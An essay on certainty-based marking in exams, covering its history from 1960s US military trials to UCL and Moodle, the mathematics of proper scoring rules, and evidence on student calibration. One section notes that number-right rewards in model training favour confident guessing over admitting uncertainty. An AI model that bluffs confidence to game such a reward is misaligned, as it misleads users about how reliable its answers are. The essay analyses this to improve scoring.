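# Certainty-based marking in exams as a precedent for rewarding honest confidence in AI models

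## What certainty-based marking is and where it came from

Certainty-based marking (CBM), also called confidence-based marking, is a way of scoring tests in which students state how sure they are of each answer. The level they state determines how many marks they gain if the answer is right and how many they lose if it is wrong. The version that has spread most widely comes from University College London (UCL) and has three levels.

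Suppose a true/false paper contains the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia". A student who correctly marks it true earns as many marks as the certainty level they chose, from 1 to 3. A student who marks it false loses nothing at level 1, 2 marks at level 2 and 6 marks at level 3. A blank scores 0, so an answer at level 1 can gain a mark but not lose one. Over many questions, students gain most by choosing level 1 when their chance of being right is below about 67%, level 3 when it is above 80%, and level 2 in between. *Using certainty-based marking*, a help page for the online course software Moodle, explains that the levels have numbers because words like "sure" mean different things to different people.

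### What ordinary marking rewards

Most multiple-choice tests use number-right scoring, which gives one mark for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. On a question with five options, a student with no idea of the answer gets 0.2 marks on average by guessing at random and none by leaving it blank. Shuford and Massengill (1966), in *Decision-Theoretic Psychometrics*, concluded that a mathematician would advise such a student never to skip a question and always to choose the option most likely to be correct, even if that likelihood is low. A correct answer then earns one mark whether it comes from firm knowledge, a vague association or a random guess. Similarly, a student who firmly believes a wrong answer gets zero, as does one who guessed it at random and would have said so.

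Negative marking, the traditional remedy for guessing, takes a fixed amount off for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank. The usual penalty on a question with n options is 1/(n−1) of a mark. With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a mark, so a blind guess averages (1/5 × 1) − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0. A simple model of the student gives the same penalty. If a student knows K answers out of N and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected number right is R = K + (N−K)/n. Solving for K gives R − W/(n−1), where W is the number wrong. In theory, this formula recovers how many answers the student knew.

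Shuford and Massengill pointed out that it does so only if every guess is completely blind, the student holds no false beliefs, and luck comes out exactly average. They thought such cases very rare. The penalty also barely changes the best strategy. A student who can rule out one option of five expects (1/4 × 1) − (3/4 × 1/4), or about 0.06 marks, from guessing among the other four, which is still better than leaving a blank. Only a student who finds all the options equally likely loses nothing, on average, by skipping.

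*Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* lists three states that negative marking can register: full knowledge for a right answer, misconception for a wrong one and no knowledge for a blank. But a lucky guess counts as full knowledge and an unlucky one as a misconception. Since guessing seldom lowers a student's score on average, much ignorance is recorded as one or the other.

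If everyone answers every question, the penalty does not change who passes. A student with R right out of N five-option questions scores R − (N−R)/4, which rises in a straight line with R, so the candidates stay in the same order. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) confirmed this with simulated exams in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*. They set each pass mark at the expected score of a student who knows half the answers and guesses the rest: 60% under number-right scoring, 50% with the quarter-mark penalty and 20% with a full mark off for each error. The same simulated students passed under all three methods. The simulation deliberately left out the possibility that real students may answer differently when errors lose them marks.

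Under CBM, two students with the same number of right answers can get different scores. Suppose each gets eight questions right out of ten. One claims level 3 for the eight right answers and level 1 for the two errors, and scores 24. The other claims level 3 throughout, loses 12 points for the two errors, and scores 12. Anthony Gardner-Medwin, the UCL physiologist behind the scheme, defends the difference in *Confidence-Based Marking*, arguing that "a lucky guess is not knowledge" and that a firm misconception is far worse than ignorance the student admits to.

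Questions without printed options have the same problem, although many teachers assume they don't. Shuford and Massengill observed that a student who can think of two possible answers to a fill-in-the-blank question is in effect answering a three-option question, where the third option is that the right answer is one they haven't thought of.

### Degrees of belief and calibration

A student who gives a 70% chance that Canberra is the capital of Australia is describing their own state of mind, since Canberra either is the capital or is not. The 70% is a subjective probability, the degree to which a person believes that a statement will turn out true, given a patchy memory and possibly muddled reasoning. Gardner-Medwin uses the Canberra example to make this point in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, the 1995 article that introduced the UCL marks.

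Checking a student's stated confidence requires many answers. If the student is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence will be right. Calibration is this agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The 1995 article reports an early set of answers from medical students, who used a bank of 376 true/false physiology questions in the seven weeks before their exams. The program showed them 6,950 questions over 107 sessions, and they skipped 7% of them.

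| Level chosen | Share of questions | Answers that were right | Chance of being right at which the level pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 56% | 50–67% |
| 2 | 20% | 71% | 67–80% |
| 3 | 48% | 83% | 80–100% |

The scale starts at 50% because a student who thought a true/false answer was less than 50% likely to be right would switch to the other one. For all three groups of answers, the percentage correct falls in the range where the chosen level gives the highest expected mark, so on average these students were well calibrated. But they were volunteers practising anonymously with nothing at stake, and some individuals were poorly calibrated. In four sessions, far fewer than 80% of the answers at level 3 were right.

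Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer, chooses level 1 each time and gets half right is perfectly calibrated but averages half a mark a question, compared with 2.55 for someone who is right 95% of the time at level 3. Moodle therefore gives strong and weak students the same targets, roughly 50%, 70% and 90% right at the three levels, although strong students have more answers at level 3.

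### From confidence weighting to Moodle

Examiners asked students how confident they were long before anyone had worked out how to reward confidence properly. In the early 1930s, the American psychologist Kate Hevner tried weighting true/false answers by the student's confidence to deal with guesses, and others followed with their own schemes. The results were disappointing, and Shuford and Massengill, in *Airman Qualifying Examination-66 Administered as a Confidence Test*, blamed the way the tests were marked. They argued that either students could not tell what a given level of confidence would earn them, or they saw that a false report earned more than an honest one. That verdict may be too sweeping, and Shuford and Massengill had a rival method to promote. They had already analysed a true/false scheme from Robert Ebel's 1965 textbook that did make it worthwhile for students to keep the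 stronger response for answers at least two-thirds likely to be right.

In the early 1960s, Masanao Toda in Japan, R. F. van Naerssen in the Netherlands, Bruno de Finetti in Italy and Thornton Roby in the United States independently found scoring methods under which people do best only by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. De Finetti, a mathematician who held that all probability is degree of belief, applied the idea to test questions in 1965, writing that "Partial knowledge exists". *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* (2004) uses that statement as the basis for the "degrees of certainty" its students attach to their answers. Shuford, Arthur Albert and Massengill combined the earlier work in 1966 and extended it to questions where students supply their own answer.

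Shuford and Massengill also had a company and a contract with the Advanced Research Projects Agency of the US Department of Defense, which gave them service members to test. In January 1968, 61 airmen at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas retook the multiple-choice part of the Air Force's entrance test. After an hour's instruction, they wrote a letter beside every option, from A for no confidence to Z for complete confidence. For every airman, the options marked Z were correct more often than those marked A.

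That rising pattern alone proves little, as Shuford and Massengill explained. A clerk who knew nothing about the questions could produce it by taking an ordinary answer sheet, putting full confidence on some of the chosen options, and splitting confidence among several options on other questions. So they also required that an airman's full-confidence answers be right more often than that airman's answers as a whole. All 61 airmen met this condition. One was right on about 92% of full-confidence answers and about 55% of all answers.

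Shuford and Massengill report in *Confidence Testing at the Officer Training School, Lackland Air Force Base* that in a second trial that September, all 98 officer candidates also met the condition on a 58-question leadership test, within the time the school normally allowed. This is decent evidence that beginners can sort their better answers from their worse ones after an hour's teaching, but weaker evidence of calibration. The five candidates whose ratings added least tended to choose 100% where 80% or 90% would have been justified.

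By mid-1970 the method had been tested in experiments in fourteen military training programmes, and several schools had adopted it. But Shuford (1970), in *Decision-Theoretic Psychometrics*, knew of no selection test that used it and no research towards one. He thought this was because test publishers had little to gain from a product that would undermine their existing ones, and because the data required new statistics. He had also come to think that the word "confidence" made the method harder to learn. When he and his colleagues stopped using the word in their introductions and spoke only of placing score wisely on the possible answers, instructors and students learned the method in under a quarter of the time.

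The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, then published a more detached assessment, *An Evaluation of the Feasibility of Confidence Testing As a Diagnostic Aid* (Echternacht, Sellman and colleagues, 1971). It compared two forms of confidence testing with ordinary multiple choice in courses for ground equipment repairmen and jet engine mechanics. With confidence testing, grades rose slightly, remedial sessions fell slightly and scoring took longer. Most of the other comparisons showed no difference.

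The UCL scheme began in 1994. Gardner-Medwin and colleagues in several London medical schools wanted to improve how students studied. Strong students could get most answers right from superficial associations, so they had little reason to check whether they understood the material. Under the scheme, students chose from three levels of certainty instead of the full range of probabilities. A computer gave the mark straight after each answer, so a student who got −6 still remembered the reasoning behind the answer. At first the scheme was only for practice. From 2001 UCL also used it in parts of its medical exams, partly because students preferred it. By 2006 its developers had changed "confidence" to "certainty" in the name.

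Moodle later made the scheme available to any teacher using its software. An early version divided the marks by three. According to Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking* for version 2.3, an unsure right answer earned 0.33 marks and a very sure wrong answer lost 2. The current version uses the original UCL marks.

### Why so few teachers use it

Making certainty-based marking available did not lead many teachers to use it. Gardner-Medwin and Curtin (2006), in *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College*, counted students at more than 30 British universities who had opened the material from campus computers, but found staff elsewhere "slow to engage" despite a warm reception at conferences. Gardner-Medwin found it puzzling that students took readily to a method teachers rarely used.

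Students liked CBM in later trials. *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* (Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj, 2022) found that, after a voluntary revision exam at the University of Ljubljana, 78% of medical students thought CBM fair and 94% thought it useful, though they would need more practice before it counted towards a grade. *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* (Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues, 2019) found that Dutch biomedical students rated their course more highly after practice tests with CBM, but their final exam scores did not rise.

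CBM also has practical problems. Students need practice before the marks are fair to them. Reusing published questions does more damage, because students who have seen an answer before can be certain of it. Pink and colleagues note that some countries legally restrict negative marks for single questions. Moodle warns that its gradebook may show most students at 100% unless an administrator changes a site-wide setting, because CBM totals can reach three times the nominal maximum. None of these problems is a serious objection in principle, but together they probably explain a good part of the puzzle.

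### Why model developers look to exams

Developers of language models face a problem that examiners have long had. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) notes that multiple-choice benchmarks for models use number-right scoring by default, which cannot distinguish a lucky guess from understanding. The paper tests six scoring schemes from education, including the UCL scheme, on 31 models. Test anxiety, one drawback that has limited such schemes in schools, should not arise with a model.

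The problem is more serious in training than in testing because training uses the marks to change the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. If the model has a one in ten chance of being right, a guess scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Training on that reward always favours the guess, and a wrong answer scores 0 whether the model states it hesitantly or with complete confidence. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI have also compared models with exam candidates in this way.

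## Setting the marks so that honest confidence earns most

The UCL thresholds of 67% and 80% follow from the marks. Suppose a student thinks an answer has probability p of being right. At level 1 a right answer earns 1 mark and a wrong one loses none, so the average is p. At level 2 a right answer earns 2 marks and a wrong one loses 2, so the average is 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2. At level 3 a right answer earns 3 marks and a wrong one loses 6, so the average is 3p − 6(1 − p), or 9p − 6.

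Each level's expected mark is a straight line when plotted against p. The lines for higher levels start lower and rise faster, and the best level for any p is the one with the highest line at that point. Levels 1 and 2 cross where p = 4p − 2, which gives p = 2/3. Levels 2 and 3 cross where 4p − 2 = 9p − 6, which gives p = 4/5.

| Chance of being right | Average at level 1 | Average at level 2 | Average at level 3 |
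|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **0.50** | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 70% | 0.70 | **0.80** | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.75 | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.60 | **2.10** |

Near a threshold, the two neighbouring levels give almost the same average mark, so small misjudgements lose very little. A student with a 70% chance of being right who chooses level 1 instead of level 2 gives up a tenth of a mark on average. Large overclaims lose far more marks. A student who is guessing with a 50% chance of being right and claims level 3 loses 1.5 marks a question on average, whereas admitting the guess by choosing level 1 would have earned half a mark.

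The calculation assumes that students care only about getting the highest average mark. Wu, Vanerum and colleagues (2021) found in *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items* that attitudes to risk affected the certainty levels their students chose, so the thresholds people act on can differ from the calculated ones.

### The rule for moving up a level

The same reasoning works for any set of marks. Moving up a level adds g to the gain if the answer is right and l to the loss if it is wrong. The move raises the expected mark when pg is greater than (1 − p)l, so the threshold for p is l/(g + l). Going from level 1 to level 2 at UCL adds 1 to the gain and 2 to the loss, so the threshold is 2/3. Going from level 2 to level 3 adds 1 and 4, so it is 4/5. Gardner-Medwin also gave these thresholds as odds of 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, the ratios of extra loss to extra gain.

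The rule also covers blanks, which count as a level with no gain and no loss. With negative marking on a five-option question, a right answer gains 1 mark and a wrong one loses a quarter of a mark, so the threshold for answering rather than leaving a blank is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. A blind guess has the same chance of being right, which is why the penalty deters so little guessing. Level 1 of the UCL scheme has no loss for a wrong answer, so its threshold is zero.

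The confidence threshold has to rise from one level to the next. In a scheme where level 2 beats level 1 above 80% but level 3 beats level 2 above 67%, anyone sure enough to prefer level 2 to level 1 would do better still at level 3. Level 2 would therefore never be the best choice. It would be just as useless if the two thresholds were equal.

The choice among levels depends only on the differences between their marks, so schemes with quite different marks can give identical incentives. Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, worked through an example with two strengths of answer. A strong answer scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, a weaker one scored 7/8 or 1/2, and a blank scored 3/4. Moving from a blank to the weaker answer gains 1/8 if the answer is right and loses 1/4 if it is wrong. Moving from the weaker answer to the strong one gains another 1/8 or loses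 another 1/2. The weaker answer therefore becomes better than a blank when the chance of being right exceeds 2/3, and the strong answer becomes the best choice above 4/5. UCL adopted the same two thresholds 28 years later.

This freedom has a limit. If UCL added 6 marks to every wrong answer, the thresholds would stay at 67% and 80%, but a wrong answer at level 1 would earn 6 marks and a right one only 1. A usable scheme must also give more marks for a right answer than for a wrong one.

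### Testing three other schemes

| Marks if right | Marks if wrong | Thresholds between levels | Largest loss as a multiple of the largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (UCL) | 0, −2, −6 | 67%, 80% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −1, −2, −3 | 50%, 50% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, −1, −4 | 50%, 75% | 1.3 |
| 20, 54, 74, 94, 100 | 10, −8, −32, −64, −120 | 35%, 55%, 62%, 90% | 1.2 |

Of the four schemes, the one with penalties of −1, −2 and −3 fails because it gives students no reason to choose level 1 or 2, although it looks the fairest because every level risks as many marks as it offers. If p is the chance of being right, the average mark is 2p − 1 at level 1, twice that at level 2 and three times that at level 3. Level 3 is therefore best whenever p is above 50%. Below that, every level loses marks on average, so a blank is best.

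Schemes like this put students who follow the instructions at a disadvantage. If two students each have a 70% chance of getting each of twenty questions right, the one who admits to being unsure and stays at level 1 can expect 8 marks, while the one who claims level 3 throughout can expect 24. Gardner-Medwin noted that a 2002 conference paper had wrongly credited this scheme to UCL. He thought it could not survive once students discovered the best strategy, and he recommended that anyone devising a new scheme plot the average marks first.

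That discovery may take a long time. According to *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity*, several of the mark scales used between 1960 and 1980 encouraged students to lie about their confidence, and students and teachers usually didn't notice. Shuford and Massengill had made a similar complaint about earlier schemes.

With penalties of 0, −1 and −4, the average marks are p, 3p − 1 and 7p − 4, and each level gives the highest average for some range of p. UCL tried this version on questions with more than two options. On a true/false question, the chance of being right cannot fall below 50%, so the original thresholds divide the possible range into three fairly even parts. On a five-option question, a student's preferred answer may have only a 30% chance of being right. Level 1 of the original scheme would cover the range from 20% to 67%, and the lower thresholds that come with the new penalties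 spread the levels more evenly.

The milder penalties had practical drawbacks despite their theoretical advantage. Gardner-Medwin examined more than 10,000 answers given under them by people practising for a biomedical admissions test, most of whom were new to the method. Their instinctive choices seemed to fit the original thresholds better than the ones used to mark them. Beginners apparently want a better than even chance of being right before they go above the lowest confidence level. Using two sets of marks for two types of question would also have given students more to remember.

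The five-level scheme that Hassmen and Hunt published in 1994 passes the test of rising thresholds. Moving from level 1 to level 2 adds 34 to the gain and 18 to the loss, so the threshold is 18/52, or 35%. Moving from level 4 to level 5 adds only 6 to the gain and 56 to the loss, so the threshold is 90%. But the levels cover very uneven ranges of confidence. Level 4 is best from 62% to 90%, while level 3 is best only from 55% to 62%. Even in that range, level 3 never beats the next best choice by more than about 1.7 marks out of 100, so a student could ignore it with hardly any effect on their marks.

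Few students could work this out from the marks during a test. Some users never saw the marks, because the testing system built on the scheme was sometimes promoted for use without showing them. The thresholds achieve little when the marks are hidden, and Gardner-Medwin considered the scheme, used that way, no more than a general encouragement to think about confidence.

### Proper scoring rules

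With a three-level scale, the teacher learns only which range a student's confidence falls in. The alternative is to let the student report any probability r, from 0 to 1, that their answer is right. A scoring rule is called proper if a student who believes this probability is p expects the highest score by reporting r = p, whatever the value of p.

The obvious rule, under which a student who states confidence r gains r marks if right and loses r marks if wrong, rewards exaggeration. If the student's chance of being right is p, the average mark is r(2p − 1), which for any p above 50% is highest when r is 100%. This is the −1, −2, −3 scheme with continuous levels. Ben-Simon and colleagues marked a test this way in 1997, and Karlsson and Lunander (2025) pointed out in *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions* that honesty was not the best strategy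 under it.

Squaring the error solves the problem. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes p and reports r has an average Brier score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right depends only on the belief. The second is the penalty for misreporting that belief, and it is zero only when r = p. A student who believes 70% adds 0.04 to the average score by claiming either 90% or 50%.

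The logarithmic rule gives a student the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what turned out to be true, which is ln r for a right answer and ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. The average score is again highest at r = p, but overclaiming now lowers it more than underclaiming does. For someone who believes 70%, reporting 90% lowers the average by about 0.15 and reporting 50% lowers it by about 0.08. The penalty also has no limit, since a student who reports 100% and is wrong scores ln 0, which is minus infinity.

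Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, found the condition that such a rule must meet on a question with two possible answers, and a method for generating a virtually inexhaustible supply of rules that meet it. There are so many because any smooth curve that bends upwards as p goes from 0 to 1 gives a rule. The straight line that touches the curve at r sets the marks for an answer reported with probability r. Its height at p = 1 is the mark if the answer is right, and its height at p = 0 is the mark if it is wrong. Because the curve bends upwards, the line that touches it at p is higher at that point than any other such line, so an honest report earns the highest mark on average. The three UCL lines work in the same way, except that they form a bent edge with two corners instead of a curve. For example, the line 9p − 6 gives the familiar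 marks of 3 at p = 1 and −6 at p = 0.

Shuford and colleagues showed that, with more than two possible answers, the logarithmic rule and its rescaled versions are the only smooth proper rules in which the score depends solely on the probability given to the correct answer. Under the Brier rule for several options, the score also depends on how the student divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

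De Finetti argued for such rules in 1965 on a more basic ground, that only subjective probability can give an objective meaning to a response and to the marks for it. Under a proper rule, a report of 70% means the student thinks the answer is 70% likely to be right, at least if the student wants the highest average mark. If the rule is improper, the student may have chosen 70% to gain marks instead, and a teacher who sees only the answer sheet cannot tell whether the report is honest.

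### How close the UCL marks come to a logarithm

Gardner-Medwin claimed in 1995 that, once a constant is added, his six marks are roughly proportional to the logarithm of the probability the student gave to the correct answer on a true/false question. This includes the marks for wrong answers, because a student who is 80% sure of a wrong answer has given the correct one a probability of 20%.

The claim is easy to check if we take the middle of each level's range as the student's confidence. In the table below, we stretched and shifted the logarithmic and Brier rules to match the UCL marks in the top and bottom rows, which does not affect whether they reward honesty.

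| Level and result | Probability given to the correct answer | UCL mark | Logarithmic rule | Brier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, right | 90% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2, right | 73% | 2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1, right | 58% | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1, wrong | 42% | 0 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 2, wrong | 27% | −2 | −2.0 | −2.9 |
| 3, wrong | 10% | −6 | −6.0 | −6.0 |

The logarithm is never off by more than about a quarter of a mark. The Brier rule is off by almost a full mark for a wrong answer at level 2. So the claim holds up well, considering that the marks are all small whole numbers.

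Using the logarithm matters because the marks for unrelated questions can then be added together. A student who gives 80% to the correct answer on one question and 50% to the correct answer on an unrelated one has given 40% to the correct pair. The logarithm of 0.4 is the sum of the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.5, so the total is the same whether the teacher marks the questions separately or as one. Gardner-Medwin thought this made the logarithm a good measure of knowledge when a test covers several aspects of a topic.

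Entropy, the basic measure of uncertainty in information theory, would not work as a marking rule. Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, observed that entropy is zero for a student who is completely certain, even if the answer is wrong. The score has to depend on how much confidence the student placed in the correct answer.

The marks don't match the logarithmic scale at the top. Level 3 covers all confidence above 80%, and a wrong answer there loses 6 marks, whereas on the stretched logarithmic scale in the table, a student who was 99% sure of a wrong answer would lose about 15. The marks also don't match on questions where students supply their own answers. Someone who is 80% sure of a wrong date may not have given the remaining 20% to the correct one, and may never have thought of it.

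### Few levels or many

Offering only a few confidence levels loses some information about the student. Shuford and Brown argued that if students can be in more states of knowledge than there are responses, some states must share a response, and the teacher can't tell those states apart. Nobody knows how many states there are, so they thought it safest to allow a very large number of responses. For a question with three options, their students picked a point inside a triangle whose corners stood for the options.

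UCL's scheme loses the most information about confidence among the surest answers. In the 1995 practice data, students chose level 3 for nearly half of all questions, and those responses don't show whether a student was 82% or 99% sure.

A finer confidence scale for the chosen answer recovers only part of the missing information. Massengill and Shuford distinguished three things people mean by guessing: answering without being completely sure, answering when all the options seem equally likely, and answering when the chosen option is tied with some of the others. None of the schemes they studied with a fixed set of choices could detect a tie of the third kind, but a fine-grained report on every option could. If students report confidence only in their chosen answer, one who puts 50% on each of two options and one who puts 50% on a single option and spreads the rest over three will both report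 50%, however many levels the scale has.

Students also have to be able to use the levels they are given. From experiments with a guessing game, *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* concluded that people can hardly distinguish more than seven degrees of confidence, and that they are more discerning near 0% and 100% than around 50%. It therefore recommended a scale of six levels, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. These findings weaken the case for a continuous scale, because much of the extra detail would be noise. They also suggest that the UCL scale is coarsest where people judge best.

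Gardner-Medwin defended using three certainty levels because they are easy to use. Students rarely described their choices as probabilities, even after he explained the principle, and he cited research showing that people handle visible risks and outcomes better than abstract probabilities. Three gains and three losses are also easy to remember. Robert Boldt derived a continuous rule with a quadratic formula in 1971, but he too converted the responses into a limited set of ratings to make the method more manageable.

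Karlsson and Lunander tried to make a continuous scale just as easy. A student who reports confidence x earns x marks if right, so 70% confidence earns 0.7. They worked out that, for an honest report to earn the most on average, the penalty for a wrong answer must grow at the rate x/(1 − x) as x rises. Adding up those increases gives a mark for a wrong answer of x + ln(1 − x) + C, where C is a constant chosen so that an honest blind guess averages zero. On a four-option question, a wrong answer loses 0.08 marks at 25% confidence, 0.55 at 70%, 1.45 at 90% and 3.66 at 99%.

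At 100% the formula gives an infinite penalty, as the logarithmic rule does. The two economists limited reports to whole percentages and set the penalty at 100% to 5 marks, the smallest whole number that would still lead a student who was 99% sure to report 99%. A student who is at least about 99.3% sure can now expect to score more by claiming 100%, but no student could judge their confidence that finely.

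A scheme needs large penalties to separate students who are very sure from those who are fairly sure. For a threshold at probability t, the extra loss for a wrong answer must be t/(1 − t) times the extra gain for a right one, which is 9 times at 90% and 99 times at 99%. If UCL added a fourth level worth 4 marks, with a threshold of 95%, a wrong answer at that level would have to lose 25 marks. The designer can reduce the loss by reducing the reward, as Hassmen and Hunt did with 6 extra marks for their top level, but then students have little reason to care about the distinction.

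Karlsson and Lunander tried their scheme on 126 statistics students, who answered 20 four-option questions after a 15-minute introduction and could consult a table of the penalties. For each student, they estimated how often answers at each confidence level were right, and used this to calculate the score the student would have had with perfect calibration. Half the students lost no more than about 1.1 marks out of 20 through misjudged confidence, and a quarter lost less than a third of a mark, but one lost about 42 marks, more than twice the maximum score.

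That student's result probably overstates the danger in a normal exam. Students earned bonus points according to rank, and everyone in the bottom fifth received one point, however low their score. A student who expected to finish there had nothing to lose by claiming 100%. The estimates for individuals also rest on 20 answers at most. Even so, when a scheme can deduct five marks for every mark on offer, a few confident errors can outweigh a whole paper of sound answers. The UCL scheme limits the loss to two marks for every mark on offer. For a short exam taken by people with little practice, that limit seems more useful than the finer detail of a longer scale. A longer scale becomes more suitable as the number of questions grows and the people answering get better at judging their own certainty.

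## Preparing students and checking that their reports are honest

Well-chosen marks make honesty the best strategy, but students may not follow it, and those who do may still be wrong about how much they know. A report is sincere if it matches what the student believes, and that belief is accurate if it is well calibrated. The marks depend only on the report and whether the answer was correct, so a teacher cannot tell from a poor score alone whether the student misreported a belief or held an inaccurate one.

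Suppose two students each choose level 3 for 40 answers and get 28 of them right, or 70%. One believed each answer was 90% likely to be right, while the other put the chance at 70% and was gambling. Their answer sheets look the same, but the first student needs to learn how often they are wrong, and the second needs to learn that gambling lowers their expected mark. Overconfidence and insincere reporting can also cancel out. A student who feels 95% sure, gets 75% of the answers right and chooses level 2 to be safe will look well calibrated despite having both faults.

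Telling whether reports are sincere, as distinct from accurate, takes other evidence. Experimenters can tell people the true odds of an event and then ask how likely it is. Anyone who understands the question and gives a different figure is misreporting. Teachers can also give similar groups of students the same questions under different marking schemes. If the groups' reports differ, at least one group is responding to the marks and not only to what it believes. Asking students afterwards how they chose their confidence levels is easier, but those who gamed the marks may not admit it.

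### Explanation, practice and feedback

UCL explained the marking scheme to students and let them practise on questions that didn't count. The practice program asked for a certainty level after each answer, and students who had second thoughts could then change the answer. At the end of an exercise, students saw what percentage of their answers were right at each certainty level.

Students can learn more from these percentages than from a total score, which mixes knowledge with judgement. A student who is right 85% of the time at level 1 knows the subject better than they think, while one who is right 60% of the time at level 3 has been overconfident or reckless. Moodle shows the same percentages and warns students who seem to overestimate or underestimate how reliable their answers are. According to its help page, getting two or three unsure answers right may just be luck.

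Gardner-Medwin found that people understood the scheme more easily by using it than by hearing about it. He noticed that some beginners, particularly staff, felt their pride was hurt by choosing anything below level 3. When students worked in groups, one person often set the level until the others realised that thinking a little worked better than a forceful personality. A few negative marks soon discouraged bravado, and timid students began to notice the marks they were missing. These are a teacher's impressions, but they suggest that a first attempt at CBM partly measures temperament.

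Other medical schools have prepared students in similar ways. *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information from multiple choice question assessments* (Tweed, Stein and colleagues, 2017) describes a course in New Zealand where a staff member explained the method at the start of a five-week module and students could then try practice questions. In Tehran, Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie explained the marks at the start of the semester and again before each of ten exams, and allowed an extra 15 seconds per question (*Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)*, 2025). *Certainty based marking in multiple choice assessments* (2025) describes a web-based test, built with the help of an AI tool, that introduces beginners to the method.

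There is less evidence than one might expect that practice improves calibration. Shuford and Massengill wrote that in a school that tested its students at least weekly, differences in this skill lasted a long time, though some techniques made many students more realistic. They gave no figures. A convincing study would compare the same students' percentages before and after practice, and include a second group that practised without seeing its percentages.

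### How much one student's results can show

The percentage of answers a student gets right at any certainty level depends partly on luck. The standard error measures how much this percentage typically varies from one set of answers to another. If every answer has an 80% chance of being right, the standard error for n answers is √(0.8 × 0.2/n), which is 6.3 percentage points for 40 answers.

Suppose a student chooses level 3 for 40 answers and gets 27 right, or 67.5%. This is well below 80% but just within the usual range of chance, since two standard errors below 80% is 67.4%. A result of 26 right would be outside that range. The same calculation gives the following limits for other numbers of answers.

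| Answers at level 3 | Standard error | Fewest right answers within two standard errors of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 6 (60%) |
| 20 | 8.9 points | 13 (65%) |
| 40 | 6.3 points | 27 (68%) |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 72 (72%) |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 304 (76%) |

This check is lenient because level 3 covers confidence from 80% to 100%, so a well-calibrated student should usually get more than 80% of those answers right. Measured against Moodle's target of about 90%, 27 right out of 40 is nearly five standard errors too low. The result therefore fits a student who was only about 80% sure of every level 3 answer, but not one who was nearly certain of many of them. A teacher should collect more answers before deciding the student is overconfident.

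In a large class, some students will fail even a lenient check by bad luck. If each of a student's 40 answers has exactly an 80% chance of being right, the student has about a 2% chance of getting 26 or fewer right. In a year group of 300 such students, that is about six people. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If several questions cover the same topic, one misconception can lead a student to get them all wrong, so percentages vary more than the table suggests.

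### Results from classrooms and exams

The certainty ratings in the 1995 UCL practice data didn't count toward a grade, and the exams that the students were preparing for didn't use CBM. On average the students were well calibrated, with 56%, 71% and 83% of their answers right at the three certainty levels. In the four clearly overconfident sessions, the percentage right at level 3 was more than three standard errors below 80%. The students in those sessions each gave 16 to 45 answers at that level. With 45 answers, a shortfall that large means getting at most 27 right.

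Gardner-Medwin also counted fifteen sessions in which results at level 2 or 3 were more than two standard errors too low. Luck alone would produce only about five, even if every student were exactly on the threshold. None of the sessions showed significant underconfidence. Many individual choices of level 3 could also have been overconfident, even though the overall accuracy at that level, 83%, was in the correct range. If half of those answers were near-certainties and right 95% of the time, the other half were right only 71% of the time and belonged at level 2.

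Gardner-Medwin later studied UCL exams that counted. He compared 331 students' answers in end-of-year exams of 500 true/false questions with their answers in voluntary exercises, where they had attempted an average of about 1,000 questions each. The students were more cautious in the exams, but he reported that UCL students on average chose certainty levels nearly optimally, and that few had percentages of correct answers outside the proper range for each level. This is better evidence about practised students than the 1995 data, but it shows only that students' reported certainty matched their results.

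Tweed and colleagues studied 330 fifth-year medical students at the University of Otago in an exam that counted towards passing their module. For each of 20 questions, students either gave an answer and rated their certainty as low, moderate or high, or chose the option "I do not know, so would ask someone or seek a reference". They were right on 807 of 1,737 low-certainty answers (46%), 1,675 of 2,867 moderate ones (58%) and 1,265 of 1,712 high ones (74%).

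The certainty ratings had little effect on the students' results. A student would fail for giving more than two high-certainty answers that were moderately or highly unsafe for a patient, however many answers were right, but nobody failed that way. An "excellent" pass required more than 15 right answers, at least three of them with high certainty. After those three, claiming high certainty gained a student nothing and carried a small risk of failing. The exam therefore shows that students can sort their answers by certainty when a grade is at stake, but it is weak evidence of whether marks keep them honest.

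It also can't measure calibration exactly, because the levels had descriptions instead of probabilities. High certainty meant the student wouldn't need to consult a colleague or a reference, so being wrong on a quarter of these answers is worrying. The 159 students who scored just below the expected standard were still clearly more accurate at higher certainty levels. Among the 20 lowest scorers, the differences in accuracy between levels were too small to rule out chance.

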